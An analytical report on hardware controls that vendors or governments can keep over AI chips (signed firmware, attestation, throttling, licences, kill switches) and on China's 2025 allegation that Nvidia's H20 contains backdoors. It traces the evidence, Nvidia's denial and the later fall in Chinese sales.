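# Buyer distrust of vendor-controllable chips and China's 2025 allegations of backdoors in Nvidia's H20

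## How a vendor or government can keep control of a chip after sale

A vendor-controllable chip is one over which its maker, or a government acting through the maker, keeps some technical control after the sale. That control can range from checking the chip's location to switching it off from another country. Governments that restrict exports of AI chips have reason to want it because chips are hard to track once sold, but buyers have reason to object because someone else could disable hardware they paid for.

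In 2025 the question became a practical one for the H20, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia. Washington has barred Nvidia from selling its leading AI processors to China since 2022 (Fortune, 2025). The Jakarta Post's *Nvidia says it will resume sales of H20 AI chips to China* (2025) attributes the ban to concern that Beijing could use them to strengthen its military. Chips above set performance thresholds need an export licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department. Nvidia responded with slower chips for the Chinese market. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to resume H20 sales in China* reported that the company announced the H20 in late 2023, after the government had banned exports of its most advanced models.

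On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 also needed a licence. Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, gives the official reason, which was that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the rule, and it took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use (Nvidia, 2025). In July, Nvidia announced that it was applying to sell the H20 again and that the government had assured it licences would be granted. The licences came in August, but Nvidia had shipped nothing under them by its next quarterly filing, which Capital Brief quoted. In the meantime, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), had summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and remote shutdown functions in the chip, as Quartz's *China questions Nvidia over fears of security risks with its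 H20 chip* reported.

Export controls of this kind apply at the point of sale. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that they depend on being able to check who uses a chip afterwards and to detect diversion, the movement of a chip to a place or user that its licence does not allow. The controls provide neither ability. This has led to interest in enforceable limits, which restrict where, how fast or for what purpose a chip may run and which the owner cannot simply switch off.

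### What the vendor already controls

An AI chip depends on its vendor long after delivery because the vendor writes and keeps revising its firmware, the low-level software that starts and manages the chip. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, is the most detailed outside account of how this works in Nvidia's products. It covers the H100, which shares its basic architecture with the H20. Nvidia publishes little about the relevant parts, so the researchers reconstructed the system from patents, open driver code and intercepted traffic between the driver and the chip.

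The vendor's hold rests on digital signatures. Nvidia keeps a private key, a secret number with which it signs each firmware file. The chip can check a signature with a matching public key but cannot produce one, and a change to any part of the file makes the check fail. Suppose a data centre installs a new Nvidia driver, the software through which the operating system uses the chip. On the H100, the following happens:

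1. The driver unpacks two firmware files that came bundled with it. They are for a small control processor inside the chip that handles start-up and manages resources.
2. The driver sends a message to a separate security processor on the chip, giving the memory address of the first file along with its hash (a short digital fingerprint) and its signature.
3. The security processor copies the file and checks the signature. If the check fails, the file does not run.
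4. The first file loads the second, checks it in the same way and starts it. The new firmware now manages the chip.

A valid signature shows that the firmware file came from the holder of the key and that nobody has altered it since. No component checks what the firmware does, so an update that fixes a bug can also add a speed limit and still pass the signature check. The owner cannot remove the limit, because an edited file would no longer match its signature.

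The owner may not be able to return to an older firmware version either. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes rollback protection, a counter inside the chip that stores the lowest permitted firmware version and can only go up. Nvidia's product brief lists this feature for the H100. The owner can still decline to install an update, but would then miss its fixes. Petrie suggests ways to prevent this too, such as making the update a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases.

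Without signature checks, anyone who broke into a data centre could install hostile firmware. But the checks also prevent the owner from installing firmware the signer hasn't approved, so the owner has to trust the signer's intentions and security. Petrie notes that a thief with the signing key could make modified firmware look legitimate, and that an employee of the manufacturer could insert a backdoor.

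The vendor also controls how a chip proves its identity. Each H100 leaves the factory with a unique, permanent identity key burned into its fuses. The chip uses this key to sign an attestation report, a statement about its identity or state that a remote party can check. The H100's report contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware. Gu and colleagues found that, to verify the report, the customer's software follows a chain of certificates up to Nvidia, checks with an Nvidia server whether any of them has been revoked, and fetches the expected hashes from another Nvidia server. A cloud customer can use the report to confirm that a rented GPU is genuine, and a regulator could use it to learn whether an owner had installed a required update.

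### Four kinds of control

The mildest kind of control only reports information about the chip. Attestation already identifies the chip, and a location check adds another measurement, usually how long signals take to travel between the chip and servers in known places. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia will require its monitoring software at non-US neoclouds, companies that rent out AI chips.

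Such monitoring could compromise the buyer's confidentiality. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, list government surveillance and the exposure of trade secrets among the risks. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, also warn that it could reach people who use the hardware for legitimate purposes. An honest owner with a poor network connection might also look like a smuggler, since a regulator could, as O'Gara and colleagues suggest, assume the worst when slow replies leave a chip's position uncertain.

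A vendor or government could also control a chip through a speed cap that can be tightened after sale. The H20 is a capped chip too, but its limits were fixed at the factory, and a buyer could read them in the specifications before paying. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) tested an adjustable cap by simulating an older Nvidia chip, the A100, and slowing parts of its memory system while it ran typical language-model calculations. When the chip's shared cache took eight times as long to respond, the calculations that produce a model's answer piece by piece lost 80% of their speed. Cutting the cache to an eighth of its size caused a similar slowdown in the stage at which a model reads its prompt.

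The added circuitry was negligible for a chip of that size, and performance settled at its new level within 80,000 clock cycles, well under a thousandth of a second. Ma and colleagues aim to restrain dangerous AI systems rather than enforce trade rules, but their design treats a person with physical access to the chip as a possible adversary and gives software no way to see or change the throttle. A buyer could lose most of the performance they paid for and might struggle to tell a deliberate slowdown from a fault.

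A chip with a renewable licence runs only while that licence is valid. The licence is a digital file that the chip reads, separate from the export licence that lets the seller ship it. In Petrie's design, a regulator signs each file, which identifies one chip, carries a serial number and allows a set number of clock cycles. When the chip starts, it looks for a valid file with a higher serial number than any it has used, and records that number so that the file cannot be reused. It then counts down the cycles as it runs and halts at zero until the owner supplies another file. Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last a little under eight days at 1.5 billion cycles a second.

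O'Gara and colleagues cite Intel On Demand as a commercial precedent. Its customers buy licences to unlock functions already present in a processor. Under one scheme that Ansari describes, a chip with an expired licence would still run, but at 1% of its computing performance. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept for AI chips would take about three months, and that a signed firmware update could add licensing to chips already sold. Petrie relied on public documents and did not know the chips' internal details, so these estimates show little more than that the idea is plausible.

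A business that buys a licensed chip depends on an office to keep issuing licences, which makes the purchase closer to a lease. Even a buyer that behaves well could be refused, since Petrie envisages that regulators could withhold licences broadly if a frontier AI system showed very dangerous capabilities. A smaller drawback of this design is that the owner loses the unused part of a licence whenever the chip loses power.

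Remote disabling is the most far-reaching of these controls. A kill switch lets someone other than the owner disable a device remotely, either by sending a command or by withholding a signal that the device needs. The second method overlaps with licensing. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes thousands of small security blocks spread through a chip, each of which would stop part of the circuitry if authorisation expired. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that if a government could deactivate chips found in a prohibited country, it might let companies keep selling to the countries in between.

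A buyer whose chips can be disabled remotely could lose all use of them at a time someone else chooses, perhaps during a political dispute. Ansari, who rated 20 hardware mechanisms for feasibility, concludes that remote disablement still needs research but that the main objection to it is political, because it would give whoever controls it leverage that many states would find unacceptable. Sharing control among several governments might help, though nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail.

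The technical rating should not reassure a suspicious buyer much. A regulator needs a switch that a determined owner cannot disable, which is difficult to build. But a buyer who fears sabotage also has to worry about crude switches, and Ma and colleagues regard a simple full-chip shutdown as easy to build.

### Existence, disclosure and the power to trigger

Public argument about these controls tends to conflate whether a capability exists, whether the seller has disclosed it, and who can trigger it. Nvidia, for example, can change a chip's firmware and documents this ability, but normally Nvidia must sign the update and the owner must install it.

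That arrangement is not a backdoor, which is a hidden way into a device that its owner neither knows of nor agreed to. A licensing scheme set out in law and in the sales contract would not be one either. Such a scheme could still let a foreign official stop a data centre. Disclosure lets a buyer refuse the product, ask for a lower price or keep a second supplier, but it does little else for a buyer who objects to that power.

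Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a company blog post from August 2025, denies that the capability exists, but its comparisons are mostly about who holds the control. Nvidia argues that features for finding or wiping a lost phone are acceptable because they are optional and the user controls them. It likens a hard-wired kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. The distinction is sound, but software updates don't fit clearly into either category. Nvidia says that it patches its products with the user's knowledge and consent, but a user who consents to installing a driver cannot read most of the firmware inside it.

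Someone other than the vendor may also be able to trigger a control. If a government can order the company to sign a file, the buyer has to decide whether to trust the government as well as the company. Petrie's remedy for licences is to require signatures from several regulators, such as two-thirds of an approved group, so that no regulator could act alone and a single stolen key would be useless.

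### Why a vendor cannot easily prove that a hidden function is absent

A single working demonstration can prove that a backdoor exists, but proving that a chip has none requires examining everything in which one could be hidden, and outsiders cannot do that on a modern AI chip. Gu and colleagues tried to read every address in a 16-megabyte range through which a host computer reaches the H100's control registers, the small stores that hold its settings, which took about 4.2 million reads. With the chip's confidential computing mode on, which hides most registers from the host, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, which could mean either that a location was empty or that its contents were hidden. Another 1,042 locations returned some other value. Nvidia has published no full description of these registers, so the researchers could count the exposed locations but could not tell what most of them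 were for, and they called on Nvidia to explain them.

Testing a chip from outside cannot rule out a hidden function, because the function could stay inactive until it receives a secret message. If that message were 128 bits long, a tester would face about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities, so the chip could pass every ordinary test and still contain the function. Attestation, which compares the firmware's hashes with a list from Nvidia, also leaves the doubt in place. A match shows that the chip is running the firmware Nvidia released, but a buyer who distrusts Nvidia has no reason to trust that firmware.

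A vendor could open its source code to inspectors, who would have to confirm that the signed files came from that code and that the factory built the chip according to the design. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* acknowledges that before outsiders could trust its scheme, they would need to investigate in detail how the chips are designed and made and how keys get into them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) says such devices would have to be fully open source and auditable before all parties could trust them.

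An honest vendor would face these obstacles too, so Nvidia's inability to prove its denial is not evidence that the H20 contained a backdoor. The denial is also weak evidence that there was no backdoor, because the blog post includes no audit or test result. Even a complete inspection would cover only the firmware installed at the time, which the next signed update could replace.

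## China's allegation against the H20 and the evidence for it

On 21 July 2025, a few days after Nvidia announced that it would resume H20 sales, China's Ministry of State Security, which runs the country's civilian intelligence service, published a warning on WeChat about foreign technology. According to Chinascope's summary, *China's Security Ministry Warns of Foreign-Made Tech 'Backdoors'*, the ministry described foreign chips and devices that leave the factory with a backdoor, which the manufacturer could activate with a particular signal to turn on a camera or microphone, or to collect data. The ministry added that hackers could misuse the remote maintenance functions that manufacturers install for after-sales service, and that someone could plant a backdoor through a software update.

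The ministry urged organisations that handle classified information to use Chinese chips and operating systems. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) lists its other advice, which was ordinary: planning for patches, updating the operating system regularly, checking device logs and watching for unusual network traffic. The advice to update regularly is in some tension with the ministry's warning about updates, although refusing updates leaves known flaws unfixed. Both accounts describe a general warning that did not identify any chip as having a backdoor.

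### The summons of 31 July

Ten days later the CAC summoned Nvidia over the same suspicion about a single product, the H20. Two days before the summons, according to Asia Times, Reuters had reported that Nvidia had ordered 300,000 more H20s, worth about $3.6 billion, from its manufacturer, TSMC. American and Chinese officials had also just finished a round of trade talks in Sweden.

The CAC's notice is only a few sentences long, and Geopolitechs gives an English translation. It opens by claiming that "serious security issues" in Nvidia's computing chips had recently come to light. The CAC did not describe the issues, list the affected models or say who had found them. A security researcher who reports a flaw normally gives at least the product, the version and what an attacker could do with the flaw.

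The CAC also noted, correctly, that US lawmakers had called for tracking and location features in exported chips. Members of both houses of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act in May, and the White House's AI Action Plan had recommended exploring location checks a week before the summons. The bill had not moved since its introduction, according to Tang (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*. A proposal to require a function in future is poor evidence that chips already on sale have it. If anything, it suggests that the sponsors thought those chips lacked the function, or at least that nobody was using it.

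The CAC's most serious claim was that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's "tracking and location" and "remote shutdown" technologies were already mature. "Mature" could mean that engineers know how to build these functions or that Nvidia had built them into the H20. Only a function already in the chip could be a backdoor, and the CAC did not explicitly say that the H20 had one. Yet it ended by requiring Nvidia to explain the security risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and submit supporting material, as if their existence were settled. The phrase also groups vulnerabilities, which are usually accidental, with backdoors, which are deliberate.

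News organisations reported the notice differently. Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025) reported that the CAC had asserted that technologies built into the H20 gave it a backdoor vulnerability, which is stronger than the CAC's own wording. The English summary from Xinhua, China's state news agency, was milder. *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) left out the word "backdoor" and described the security risks as alleged. Ma's *Zero tolerance for chips with security risks* (2025), in the state-run China Daily, quoted experts on what would happen to Nvidia's business if the risks were validated.

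### Who the American experts probably were

The CAC never named its experts. The German technology site Heise knew of no confirmation that such mature technologies existed, and its *"Sophisticated" backdoors* (2025) questioned which experts the regulator meant.

The CAC's statement about American experts most likely originated in an article published almost three months earlier, Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). Its main source was Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who had worked as a particle physicist and designed chips. He said that the technology to track chips after sale was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. Independent technical experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed. On the day of the summons, CGTN, the Chinese state broadcaster's English service, published *Nvidia summoned by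 China's cyberspace watchdog over security risks* (2025), which put Foster's remark directly after the CAC's statement. This placement shows that state media had Foster in mind, but it doesn't confirm that the CAC did.

Foster's remarks support half of the CAC's claim that the technologies for tracking chips and for stopping unlicensed chips from starting up are both mature. Foster wanted rules for both functions and described the tracking technology as available. Reuters reported that blocking start-up would be more complex to implement, and Foster still wanted to ask chipmakers how they would do it.

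Tim Fist, a former engineer at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the tracking would give a chip's location only at the country level. Reuters also reported that Google already tracked AI chips in its data centres, but Google was tracking its own equipment. Nvidia said it could not track its products after selling them.

Fist had also co-written the other probable source, *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), with Onni Aarne and Caleb Withers. The report came from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, in collaboration with IAPS. It found that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already had many of the features a government would need to enforce rules through the hardware. Apple used these features to keep unauthorised applications off the iPhone, and Google used them to check remotely that nobody had compromised the chips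 in its data centres.

CNAS proposed building on these features by putting a security module in every high-performance AI chip. The module would block the chip from working unless it had current firmware and, where the rules required one, a current operating licence. Existing chips had only some of the necessary parts, and CNAS estimated that leading companies would need between 18 months and four years to add the rest, mostly because the hardware would have to resist tampering by the chip's owner. In the meantime, a firmware update could add an early version of the licence to exported chips.

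A Chinese official could reasonably conclude from this that Nvidia was able to build a remote shutdown function. The long estimate offers little reassurance, because a secret switch could be much simpler than a lock designed to resist tampering by the chip's owner. But CNAS described what companies could add. It did not report that Nvidia had added it, and it argued that its scheme needed no backdoors.

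### What a summons allows the regulator to do

The CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Geopolitechs identifies the relevant provisions as Articles 56, 44 and 64 respectively. Under all three, a government department that discovers a significant security risk may summon those responsible and require them to fix it. Some of the provisions also cover security incidents. The Personal Information Protection Law also lets the department order an outside audit of how a company handles personal data.

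These provisions apply to organisations that run networks or process data, so they fit a company that sells them chips poorly. Article 60 of the Cybersecurity Law fits better, because it covers companies that fail to deal promptly with security defects in their products or to report them. The authorities first warn the company and order it to correct the problem. If it refuses, or if its failure harms cybersecurity, they can impose fines, which in July 2025 ranged from 50,000 to 500,000 yuan for the company and from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for the managers directly responsible. The maximum for a company was about $70,000, which is trivial compared with Nvidia's new order from TSMC.

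Under Chinese law, a summons is not normally a penalty, and it is separate from a cybersecurity review, which has much heavier consequences. The Cybersecurity Review Office can begin a review when a member of the review system, such as a ministry, believes that a product may affect national security, but it first needs approval from the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. If the product fails, operators of critical infrastructure have to stop buying it, as happened with the American memory-chip maker Micron in 2023. Officials had not used the term "cybersecurity review" about Nvidia when Geopolitechs wrote, but Geopolitechs thought one could follow if Washington kept pushing for location checks.

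Some descriptions of the summons don't make this distinction clear. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration opened investigation into Nvidia regarding chip security features* (2025) calls it a formal investigation. The experts in TMTPost's *Nvidia Denies Backdoors in H20 AI Chips* describe it as early supervision to prevent risks, which fits the law better. A summons can also end without further action. Chen (2025), in *For Nvidia*, gives the example of Walmart, which Chinese authorities had summoned that March.

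Chen, who wrote about the case for clients of the consultancy The Asia Group, also cited sources close to the CAC who said the regulator was concerned about future risks, amid warnings that the United States might one day disable Nvidia's chips remotely. They said it wanted to use the meeting to warn Nvidia and other American chip companies. Chen judged the summons to be a political signal, probably for a domestic audience, and noted that the H20 had been on sale in China since late 2023. If Chen's sources were right, the CAC could have called the meeting without having found anything in the H20.

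### Nvidia's denial and its case against built-in controls

Nvidia replied the same day, saying its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. But People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, demanded "convincing security proofs" before Nvidia could regain the market's trust, Gulf Daily News reported.

On 5 August Nvidia published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor "Kill Switch" in AI Chips* attributes to the company's chief security officer, David Reber. The post assures customers that Nvidia's chips contain no such functions and urges American policymakers not to require them.

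Nvidia's main argument to policymakers is that a built-in switch weakens security by creating a single point of failure. Anyone who gains the means to trigger it can use it on every chip that has one. Nvidia points out that its processors run in hospital scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems as well as AI data centres, so the damage could spread far beyond an export dispute. It says good security relies on several independent safeguards, so that the failure of one does not compromise the whole system.

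When researchers discovered Spectre and Meltdown, two accidental weaknesses in computer processors, governments and companies worked together to remove them. Reber also argues that it would therefore make little sense for a government to order companies to create a new weakness. Reber's historical example is the Clipper chip, an American encryption device from the 1990s with built-in government access.

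This is a strong argument against a master shutdown key. Nvidia is more exposed to the same argument than the post implies, because a thief who had its firmware signing key could also threaten chips around the world. But an owner normally has to install new firmware before it can do any harm, whereas a hard-wired switch would be in the chip from the start.

Supporters of location checks reply that Nvidia has lumped very different functions together. *The Chip Security Act*, from the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the bill, argues that unlike a hidden, undocumented backdoor, a location check could be public and do only one thing. Signal timing would place the chip to within about 50 miles, and the software could not slow the chip, turn it off or read its data. The check would require no new hardware because it would use channels that Nvidia already maintains for attestation.

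The advocates are right that a disclosed check of this kind is neither a backdoor nor a kill switch. Nvidia's warning about single points of failure also applies much less to such a check, because an attacker who took it over would learn where chips were but could not disable them.

It is harder to guarantee that the function would stay narrow, because a location check that arrives in a software update could change in the next one. The group also says that the chip's owner would control the software, which is difficult to reconcile with the software's purpose of catching owners who smuggle chips. An owner could presumably block the signal, but a missing signal would attract attention. The companies that collected the data would have to notify the American authorities of credible evidence of diversion, so company control would give a Chinese buyer little reassurance.

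### Yuyuan Tantian's technical account

Five days after Nvidia's post, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, tried to explain how a backdoor could work. Its *How the United States Installs 'Backdoors' in Chips* (2025) gave far more detail than the CAC had, and cited Foster and the CNAS report for what American technology could do.

Yuyuan Tantian first described a hardware backdoor. It said a manufacturer could add a shutdown circuit to the H20's power management module and set it to act after a certain period of use, or at a certain temperature or voltage. The circuit could cut power to the processor or make the voltage unstable, and would need no outside signal. The example it gave was a chip that shuts down after 500 hours.

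A chip running around the clock in a data centre would reach 500 hours in about three weeks. Chinese companies had been using H20s for much longer than that, and a wave of failures would have been hard to miss, so the example cannot describe the chips already in service. A circuit with a much longer timer, or one triggered by an unusual voltage, could have gone unnoticed. A security expert from the Chinese company Qianxin told Yuyuan Tantian that such a circuit would be relatively easy, but expensive, to add during production.

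The article also suggested that the firmware that starts the chip could be changed to check the chip's location or authorisation and, if the result was wrong, prevent it from starting, disable some features or reduce its performance. Yuyuan Tantian pointed out that Nvidia sold the H20 almost exclusively to China, so a switch in that model would affect almost only Chinese users. This is one of the article's better points, because a secret switch in a chip sold worldwide would also put American and allied customers at risk, and the H20's restricted market removes most of that deterrent.

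Another possible route for a backdoor was CUDA, the Nvidia software platform developers use to write programs for its chips. Users have to install new software to get the latest features, and a driver update could carry an instruction that activates a backdoor. With an internet connection, the software could also report the chip's location, copy files, record keystrokes or capture the screen.

The firmware and update routes fit what Gu and colleagues found in the H100. But software on the host computer would copy files and record keystrokes, and this would not require anything hidden in the H20. A data centre could block or inspect outgoing traffic to prevent its chips from reporting their location, but this would not stop a timer.

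Yuyuan Tantian described all of these as things that Nvidia or the US government could do. It offered no circuit, firmware file or recorded traffic from an actual H20. It based its suspicion on a loose reading of CNAS. The think tank had suggested that Washington could ease export rules for companies that added security features to their chips. Yuyuan Tantian presented this as an exemption for companies that installed backdoors, then called the decision to allow H20 exports a cause for concern. This implied that Nvidia might have won permission by agreeing to such a deal, but the article contained no evidence of one.

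Yuyuan Tantian also criticized the H20's performance and energy efficiency, weaknesses unrelated to security that buyers could have learned about before paying. It said the chip had only about 20% of the H100's overall computing power and 41% fewer processor cores. It put the H20's energy efficiency at 0.37 trillion operations per second per watt, below the 0.5 it gave as China's energy-saving standard. The article concluded that consumers could choose not to buy a chip that was neither green, advanced nor safe.

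### Trackers in server shipments

A few days later, Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips that they thought smugglers might divert to China. The report, carried by The Nation Thailand as *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025), relied on two people with direct knowledge of the practice and five others in the server supply chain.

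The trackers were usually in the packaging of servers from companies such as Dell and Super Micro. In one 2024 case, investigators put large trackers on the shipping boxes of Dell servers with Nvidia chips, and smaller ones inside the packaging and the servers themselves. Another source had seen pictures and videos of resellers removing trackers, some about the size of a smartphone. BIS typically took part in these operations, sometimes with Homeland Security Investigations and the FBI. American investigators have used trackers for decades on other export-controlled goods, such as aeroplane parts.

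Dell said it was not aware of a government initiative to put trackers in its shipments. Nvidia said it did not install secret tracking devices in its products.

These trackers were separate devices added to shipments. They did not use the chip's circuits or firmware, could not turn it off, and were useless once a reseller removed them. They also went only into selected shipments under investigation, while the CAC's complaint was about a chip that Nvidia could sell to China with a licence. The report therefore does not support the claim that the H20 had a backdoor.

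The report of hidden trackers may count slightly against the claim that the chip can report its location, since investigators who could ask a chip where it was would have less need to hide a phone-sized device in its box. However, a function known only to Nvidia or an intelligence agency would not help a customs investigator. The report matters more as evidence that American authorities were willing to put covert devices in commercial servers without telling the buyer. A Chinese company that already doubted Washington's restraint could reasonably have taken this as a reason to keep doubting it.

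### Whether the H20 had a backdoor

No one, including the CAC, appears to have publicly demonstrated a hidden tracking or shutdown function in the H20. The public case that one exists consists of American proposals, expert opinions about what is feasible, and Chinese descriptions of how someone might do it.

Nvidia could add such a function through a signed firmware update. In November 2026, Martin reported that Nvidia has a monitoring requirement for neoclouds outside the United States, which suggests that monitoring chips in the field is practical. But that program is disclosed and came later, so it is not evidence of what was in the H20 in July 2025.

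Several Chinese commentators treated the mere possibility of a backdoor as grounds for suspicion. Asia Times quotes the technology columnist Wang Xinxi, who wrote that Nvidia might already have added tracking, since its chips have private areas of encrypted data that could hide a backdoor. Another commentator, citing Zhou Hongyi, the chairman of the security company Qihoo 360, argued that someone could insert malicious code while a chip was being made, packaged or tested, and that users would struggle to find it. Both points are technically reasonable, but they apply to almost any complex chip that the buyer did not make, so they are not evidence of anything unusual about the H20.

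To prove hidden tracking, investigators would need to record an H20 sending out information about its location, and show that the chip or its firmware was responsible and that Nvidia had not disclosed this. To prove a kill switch, they would need to find the command or condition that stops the chip and reproduce the shutdown on another H20 in a different server. They would then need to trace the shutdown to a circuit or a signed firmware file, because an ordinary bug can also crash a chip. A leaked design document could help them find the function, but they would still want to see it work.

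Investigators would also have to distinguish vulnerabilities in the chip from those in the server around it. Large servers contain a management controller, a small computer that lets administrators run the machine remotely. Nvidia explains in a post for developers that these controllers can install firmware, control how a server starts, and work independently of the operating system. The post also discusses weaknesses that researchers found in them. If someone shut down a server full of H20s through its management controller, it would be a serious security failure but would not show that the H20 had a kill switch.

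China was well placed to look for evidence, because its companies owned large numbers of H20s and the CAC had demanded Nvidia's documents. It also had a reason to publish whatever it found, since proof of an American backdoor would have done more to turn buyers towards Chinese chips than complaints about energy efficiency. The lack of a published finding is stronger evidence against a function that regularly reports a chip's location, which has to send messages that a data centre could detect, than against a switch that has never been used. Chinese agencies might also have kept a discovery secret to protect their methods. A backdoor in the H20 looks unlikely, but nobody outside Nvidia can rule it out.

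Nvidia again denied the allegation on 22 August, when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the H20 had never had a backdoor and that he hoped the company's response to the Chinese government would be sufficient (Fortune, 2025). By then Chinese authorities had discouraged companies from using the chip, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

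In September the CAC told companies to stop testing and ordering a different Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. The decision was not public, and Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) cites people familiar with the matter. Chinese regulators did announce a finding against Nvidia that month, but it concerned competition law. *Nvidia violated antimonopoly laws, China says* (Chan, 2025) reports their preliminary conclusion that Nvidia had broken the conditions of its purchase of Mellanox, a networking company.

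In December 2025, Digital Policy Alert's record of the H20 case contained only the summons and listed the matter as still under deliberation. As of December 2026, the CAC does not appear to have published a finding on whether the chip has a backdoor.

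## What Chinese buyers did after the allegation

The summons did not restrict buyers. Chinese companies could still order the H20 in August 2025 if Nvidia had an American licence to ship it. Their behaviour changed because officials told them, mostly in private, to buy less. The evidence for those instructions comes largely from journalists' unnamed sources, but Nvidia's quarterly results can be used to check it.

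### How H20 sales collapsed

On 12 August Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had spent several weeks sending firms notices discouraging use of the H20. The strongest warnings were against using it for government or national security work, whether by state enterprises or private companies.

Reuters reported the same day that officials had asked companies including Tencent and ByteDance why they needed H20s when they could buy Chinese chips. The officials were also worried that the information Nvidia collected from customers for its American licence applications could include sensitive data. That concern would have applied even to a chip with no hidden functions. According to Reuters, the officials had not ordered the companies to stop buying H20s.

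Nvidia nevertheless prepared for lower demand. Later in August, news reports said it had asked suppliers, including Samsung and the packaging company Amkor, to pause work on the H20. It had ordered 300,000 more H20s from TSMC only a month earlier.

Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter when the licence rule came in. In the next quarter, which ended in late July, it sold none to China and about $650 million worth to a customer elsewhere. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia left the H20 out of its forecast for the following quarter but estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of the chips to China if "geopolitical" issues were resolved.

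Nvidia sold about $50 million, according to VectorShift's summary of the November earnings call, or 2.5% of the low end of that range. Its total revenue that quarter was $57 billion (Nvidia, *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, 2025). The company said large orders had never materialised, and blamed geopolitics and stronger competition in China.

Besides the Chinese notices, uncertainty in Washington may account for some of the lost H20 sales. The Trump administration wanted 15% of the proceeds, but by late August it had not published a rule setting out the arrangement. Still, from August Nvidia had licences to sell to some customers, and its July order to TSMC suggests that it expected people to buy the chips. Chinese pressure probably accounts for much of the shortfall, though the sales figures cannot show how much.

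### Instructions on other foreign chips

Nvidia had also designed another chip for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. The Financial Times reported that several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of these chips and had started testing them with server suppliers before the CAC's September instruction against them.

Other Chinese companies had already decided against the 6000D. Reuters had reported a day earlier that some large technology firms considered it expensive for what it did. In tests it performed worse than Nvidia's RTX 5090, which Washington had banned from sale to China but buyers could find on the grey market for less than half the price. These companies were rejecting one Nvidia product because a smuggled one was better value, which is hard to reconcile with a general fear of Nvidia hardware.

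According to Reuters, the government imposed a broader restriction in November 2025, telling state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips they had installed or cancel plans to buy them, while officials would decide case by case about projects closer to completion. The restriction covered AMD and Intel as well as Nvidia, so the government was no longer responding to a suspicion about a single model. Private data centres without state funding could keep the chips they had.

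### The H200 in 2026

Washington then offered China a much better chip, the H200, which belongs to the same Hopper generation as the H20 but has none of the reductions Nvidia made for export. President Trump said in December 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping, that he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers. In January the United States began reviewing applications individually, subject to security conditions. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, the chips faced a 25% tariff and had to pass through the United States on their way to China.

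Beijing's response was less consistent. Reuters reported in mid-January that customs officers had been told not to let the H200 in, and two weeks later that the government had approved a first batch of several hundred thousand for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. But in April the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to Chinese companies. By May the United States had cleared ten Chinese firms to buy the chip, but deliveries were still negligible in July, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026).

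The first H200 deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent received some chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Beijing was granting import licences case by case. Each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside the mainland, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Although shipments had begun, Nvidia's forecast for the quarter to 25 October assumed no revenue from AI processors for Chinese data centres (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*).

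That forecast was too low. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter, about 2.1% of its $115.8 billion revenue, according to *黃仁勳一走風向就變了！代理執行長證實：輝達H200停止銷往中國* (黃, 2026). Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia planned to charge Chinese customers about $27,000 per H200. At that price, $2.4 billion would pay for roughly 89,000 chips.

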